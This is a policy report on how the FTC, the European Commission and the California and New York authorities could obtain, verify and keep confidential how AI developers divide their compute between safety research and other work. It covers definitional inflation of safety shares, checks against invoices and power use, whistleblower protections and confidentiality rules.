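The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection and competition agency, can order companies to file special reports or answer written questions about their business, conduct and management, even if it does not suspect a violation. This power, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, is better suited than any subpoena to finding out how AI developers divide their compute. In January 2024 the FTC used it to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, in which access to compute was a central issue.

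An older FTC programme is an even closer precedent for demanding a compute split. In the 1970s the FTC ordered several hundred large manufacturers to divide their sales, costs and profits among their lines of business. Many did not keep accounts in that form and objected to the cost of producing the figures. A federal appeals court upheld the orders in 1978. The FTC could rely on that decision if a developer said it had never divided its compute by purpose.

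Under section 6(b), the FTC could ask every large developer for its chip-hours in the same five categories, including serving customers, which accounts for 45% of the invented developer's total. It would not have to find a misleading statement first. The FTC would normally need clearance from the White House budget office to send identical questions to ten or more companies, but there are fewer than ten leading developers.

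The FTC was already looking into the industry in autumn 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* refers to reports that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. In that probe, the FTC could issue orders under section 6(b), or demands tied to suspected violations, which would have to stay closer to those violations. No public source up to early December 2026 shows that the FTC has asked developers how they divide their compute. The attorneys general need a better reason to ask than the FTC does, but they do not need the agreement of an administration that has opposed slowing AI development.

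## Whether the figures could be checked, and who could see them

A regulator that obtains a developer's compute split still has to decide whether to believe it. Inventing a figure can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, so a developer takes less risk by defining the categories in its own favor, which is usually legal if it discloses the definitions.

### How definitions change the safety share

The hypothetical developer labels 3% of its compute as safety. It could report a much higher safety share from the same logs by leaving some compute out of the total, or by counting all the unlabelled work of its AI research agents as safety.

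| Safety as a share of | Labelled work only | With all agent work |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 3% | 8% |
| Compute not used for customers | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| The same, without large training runs | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The developer could defend the last row by arguing that large training runs are production and that only experiments are research. The second column is harder to defend, but without labels on the agents' jobs, an outsider could not easily show it was wrong. If a rule required 10% for safety without defining its terms, two of the six figures would meet it. The developer could also report 3% in one quarter and 5.5% in the next without reassigning any chips.

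Definitions can affect policy conclusions too. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that needs more compute for safety and can take it from customers or from capability research. In his baseline, taking it from capability research harms customers less if that research uses more than about 64% of the compute, even when customers could use every chip freed from research. Gan places one developer above that threshold because at least 73% of its compute spending in 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers.

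But that 73% includes free users and safety work. The figure matches Anthropic's accounts, for which Tom's Hardware estimated that free access took up to 7% of the total. Safety work may have taken another 4%. Subtracting 7% and 4% leaves about 62%, just below Gan's threshold. This shows how much can depend on what a category includes, but it doesn't refute Gan's conclusion, because the 4% is a rough figure.

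### Work with two purposes

Gan notes that it is hard to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can make models more capable. This matters for any rule that fixes a safety share in advance, because in his simulations such a commitment has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability.

Training on people's ratings of a model's answers, for example, can teach the model both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions better. Suppose that 2 million of the developer's 20 million chip-hours for large training runs went to this. The company could reasonably count all of it as safety, which would raise its safety total from 3 million to 5 million chip-hours, or 9.1% of the compute not used for customers. If a quarter of the training examples concerned dangerous requests, the company could also reasonably count only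 that quarter, and the share would be 6.4%.

Evaluations raise a different problem, because the same test can inform different decisions. A test of whether a model can break into computer systems is safety work when its results determine whether the company releases the model. Researchers may also run the same test to find out which training method produces the more capable model. The scheduler logs would look the same in both cases, so the regulator would have to ask who received the results and what they decided.

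Monitoring of AI agents is even harder to classify. Software that reads the agents' commands and blocks dangerous ones reduces risk, but it also catches ordinary mistakes and lets a company run more agents with fewer staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it to get the desired results, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. That definition covers quality control as well as safety, so a developer that used it to classify its compute could count nearly all its monitoring as safety work.

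A regulator could account for work that is only partly about safety by asking for two figures, one for work whose only purpose is safety and one for all work that has safety among its purposes. The gap between them would show how much the safety figure depends on how the company classifies mixed work. The regulator could also ask the company to keep its definitions fixed from one quarter to the next, so that the figures can at least be compared over time.

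The agents' unlabelled jobs may be easier to classify than they look. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and other intermediate output, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. The random sample of 400 jobs proposed for an information request would also be precise enough. If half the sampled jobs turned out to be safety research, and the jobs were of similar size, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way. The agents use 5% of all compute, so this is a quarter of a percentage point of the total. Disagreements between reviewers about what counts as safety research could easily change the figure by more than that.

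Chan and colleagues list compute distribution among the measures companies can track fairly easily, but recommend combining several measures because none is reliable alone. For example, if the invented developer gave safety 3% of its compute but 20% of its researchers, the low compute share might only mean that the work needs few chips. If both shares were low, the nature of the work would be a less convincing explanation.

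### Checking the total against invoices and power use

A developer can make its safety share look larger by understating its total compute. Suppose it rented 10 million chip-hours for capability experiments from a second cloud company and left them out of its answer. Safety would appear to take 6.7% of the compute not used for customers instead of 5.5%. That cloud company's invoices would reveal the omission, but only if the regulator knew the company was a supplier. The regulator should therefore request a list of every data centre and cloud host. An attorney general could then subpoena the hosts to check it.

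Electricity use gives a rougher check. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, 100 million chip-hours use 150 gigawatt-hours. The missing 10 million would have used 15 gigawatt-hours, which should show up on an electricity bill. A small omission would be harder to find, because power use varies with the type of job and idle chips also use some electricity.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A power meter therefore can't show whether training was for safety. Software can classify jobs more accurately in cloud data centres where the customer cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

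Researchers studying how countries could verify an agreement on AI have developed a more thorough method called compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how an inspector would measure the compute a data centre used, then check that the declared jobs account for a high fraction of it, ideally all. To check a declared job, the inspector can rerun part of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a digital receipt for each job. The receipts should add up to the data centre's capacity and need not reveal the details of the work.

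Some checks can rule out one use of chips without showing what the chips were actually used for. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), training and other AI work are hard to tell apart on the chip itself, because both consist of basic arithmetic. But a group of chips with restricted connections to the rest of the cluster can't take part in a large training run. A regulator could use this to confirm that the chips the developer assigned to customers were not used to train its next model, though those chips could still have run small experiments.

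*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared jobs match the fingerprints. The method could expose undeclared work, but it does not assess whether a declared job complies with the rules. For example, an inspector could confirm that a job ran for the 50,000 chip-hours the company declared and still disagree with the label "safety".

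These methods are mostly research proposals, and none of the three legal regimes expressly lets a regulator make a developer install the equipment. For now, regulators would have to rely on invoices, electricity bills and samples of the developer's own logs.

### Liability and sworn testimony

The prospect of a fine for a misleading answer should deter a developer from inventing chip-hours or hiding a data centre. The European Commission's procedural rules also let it reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so a company that concealed compute to end an investigation could face that investigation again.

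Liability for false answers works less well when the problem is how a developer classifies its computing. If the developer reports that 14.5% went to safety and explains that it counted all agent work as safety, a regulator may find the definition absurd but would struggle to call the answer false. The regulator would have a much stronger case if the company hid the definition or if its managers used a different one internally.

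Sworn testimony is the best way to find out how and why projects were tagged, and of these regulators only the attorneys general can compel it. A lawyer could ask the engineer who manages the scheduler who chose the project tags and whether anyone changed them shortly before a report was due. If a project called "reasoning" was renamed "safe reasoning" in the last week of the quarter, the logs might show the change but not the reason for it. Lying under oath is a crime, so a witness who lies risks personal punishment, whereas a fine would fall on the company. Testimony is less useful for quantities, since few people remember how many chip-hours a team used months earlier.

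### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that a label is misleading long before a regulator asks about it. *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026) describes the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which lets people with a professional connection to a provider report harmful practices anonymously, in any EU language, and upload documents through a secure inbox. But protection against retaliation is being introduced in stages, and EU protection may be of limited use to a researcher whose employer and job are in San Francisco.

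California's SB 53 has more detailed protections. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for giving certain information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services is not on this list. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53.

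Both conditions limit how far the law protects employees who disclose compute figures. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but the engineer who runs the scheduler and can see the whole split might not. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, and that law protects other employees who report violations. A low safety share doesn't meet the second condition, because it is neither a violation nor a specific danger. An employee would have a stronger case if the company had promised 10% of its compute to safety in its safety framework and the logs showed 5.5%.

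If a covered employee sues over retaliation, she must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter. A board could therefore learn before any regulator that the company's published compute figure was wrong.

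New York's final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general whistleblower law still applies to employees who report violations or serious dangers to public safety.

### Confidentiality in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act sets the basic duty of confidentiality. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, everyone involved in applying the Act should protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. They should also protect the Act's effective implementation, so confidentiality limits what officials may reveal but is a poor reason for a company to refuse to answer them. A compute split would almost certainly count as confidential business information if the company had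 not published it.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because they can claim trade secrecy with little evidence. The procedural rules the Commission adopted a year later partly answer this criticism. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company justify its claim for each document or part of a document. It can also demand a redacted version with a short description of everything the company removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

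The Commission can also disclose information that is not secret, or for which there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. It must first tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. It is hard to imagine an overriding interest in the exact number of chip-hours one team used. The case for disclosure would be stronger if customers had relied on a published claim about safety compute that the Commission had found to be false.

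Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must promise to keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission has to check their security arrangements before it appoints them. It can dismiss an expert who fails to protect business secrets.

Rivals could come closest to seeing each other's figures when one of them has to defend itself against the Commission. If the Commission accused the invented developer of giving its evaluation teams too little compute, and compared it with three competitors, the developer would have a right to see the evidence once the Commission had sent its preliminary findings. Its own staff would receive redacted versions, but its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally see the competitors' figures in full.

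These advisers may use the documents only for that case or related proceedings. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the three years after it. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. If a company volunteers its compute figures and they end up in the file of such a case, the company counts as having agreed that the Commission may grant this kind of access.

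### Public records and redaction in California and New York

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request a state agency's documents. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents, reports on the risks of internal use, and reports from covered employees. A journalist therefore could not use the Act to obtain an internal-use summary that disclosed how many chips the research agents used. SB 53 does not exempt records that the attorney general obtains by subpoena, but the state's general exemption for the attorney general's investigations should usually cover them. These records could still become public if the state used them in court and the judge did not seal them.

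SB 53 has a separate rule for documents that developers must publish, such as their safety frameworks. A developer may redact them where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If the invented developer published its framework with the promised safety share blacked out, the public would know that a number existed, and the attorney general could demand it until at least 2031. The five-year rule does not cover the scheduler logs behind the number.

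The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same redaction rule. Its public-records exemption resembles California's but covers only incident reports and reports on internal-use risk. The exemption mistakenly refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as covering the summaries, since section 1422 requires a confidential way to submit them.

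The gap would matter more if DIGIT adopted a rule requiring compute reports. Those reports would be a new kind of document, and the exemption would not clearly cover them unless DIGIT made them part of the internal-use summary. Without that coverage, developers would depend on New York's general exemption for trade secrets, and they might have to defend their claim to it for each request. DIGIT could reduce disputes by specifying in the rule which figures it would publish.

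### Sharing between regulators and publishing totals

Incident reports and internal-use summaries remain exempt from New York's public-records law when DIGIT passes them to "other governmental entities." The act does not define that phrase, which could include California's attorney general. DIGIT "may consider" the risk to trade secrets when it shares these documents. California's Office and attorney general can send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" the same risk when they do.

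Attorneys general often investigate together, as 42 of them did with OpenAI, and they can agree on how to handle one another's evidence. A regulator in Brussels and one in New York could also ask the developer to waive confidentiality between them, as competition authorities often do in merger cases. The company might agree so that it doesn't have to prepare the same table twice. Even without exchanging figures, the regulators could agree on common categories and a common unit, since that wouldn't require sharing confidential information.

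Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly of industry-wide totals, and name compute distribution as a promising candidate for it. New York has the clearest basis for publishing such totals. From 2028, DIGIT may include in its annual report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, provided this does not compromise trade secrets. The Commission's rules bar it from disclosing documents or information to the extent that they contain business secrets, so it should be able to publish a total that does not reveal any one company's figures.

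Such a total is hard to construct with so few leading developers. Suppose the invented developer uses 100 million chip-hours and two competitors use 20 million each. A regulator reports that the three together used 140 million chip-hours, 4% of them for safety. The invented developer knows that 3 million of those 5.6 million safety hours were its own, so it can subtract its figures and find that its competitors used an average of 6.5% of their chip-hours for safety. If there were only one competitor, the developer could calculate that company's exact share.

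Publishing ranges would reveal less than publishing exact figures. A regulator could report that two developers gave safety under 5% of their compute and three gave it between 5% and 10%, without naming them. It could also wait a year before publishing. The delay would protect current plans, because a compute split can change substantially within months, but the figures would come too late for anyone who wanted to know whether developers were slowing down now.

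### The case for secrecy

Companies have a commercial interest in keeping the split secret. Competitors could infer from a sudden rise in training compute that a new model was coming, and a large share for research agents could reveal where the company expected progress. A cloud host that knew a customer was short of chips could ask for a higher price. The case for secrecy is stronger for plans and current figures than for last year's shares, and Anthropic's decision to estimate its own safety share suggests that not every such figure is too sensitive to disclose.

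Companies can also object that the figures would mislead people. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticises an early draft of the Code of Practice. It recommends removing disclosures, such as the compute used for inference, that people could misinterpret because there is no standard way to track and report them. The invented developer's six safety shares support this point. Readers who saw 3% for one company and 14.5% for another might conclude that the second cared far more about safety, when the two had counted differently.

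But that mainly supports common definitions. It gives little reason to withhold the figures from a regulator, who can ask what a category includes and inspect a sample of jobs. The paper is more convincing when it warns that requiring a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current ways of assessing risk and discourage better tools. A required share of compute could do the same, because a developer that found a test needing less compute would have to use what it saved on something else it could call safety.

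A regulator can also act on data the public never sees. If the AI Office learned in confidence that an evaluation team had been short of compute, it could evaluate the model itself. An attorney general could sue over a false claim without first publishing the developer's logs. Neither would need to tell competitors how the company divides the rest of its chips.

Secrecy would still prevent outside researchers from using the figures to test claims about why AI research is speeding up, and would make it hard for the public to tell whether a regulator had ignored a worrying answer. The regulator could avoid some of these problems by publishing its findings without the data. If several developers agreed to slow down, for instance, it could state whether each had kept its R&D compute below the agreed limit. Competitors and the public would then have to trust the regulator's checks, rather than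 the companies' word alone.
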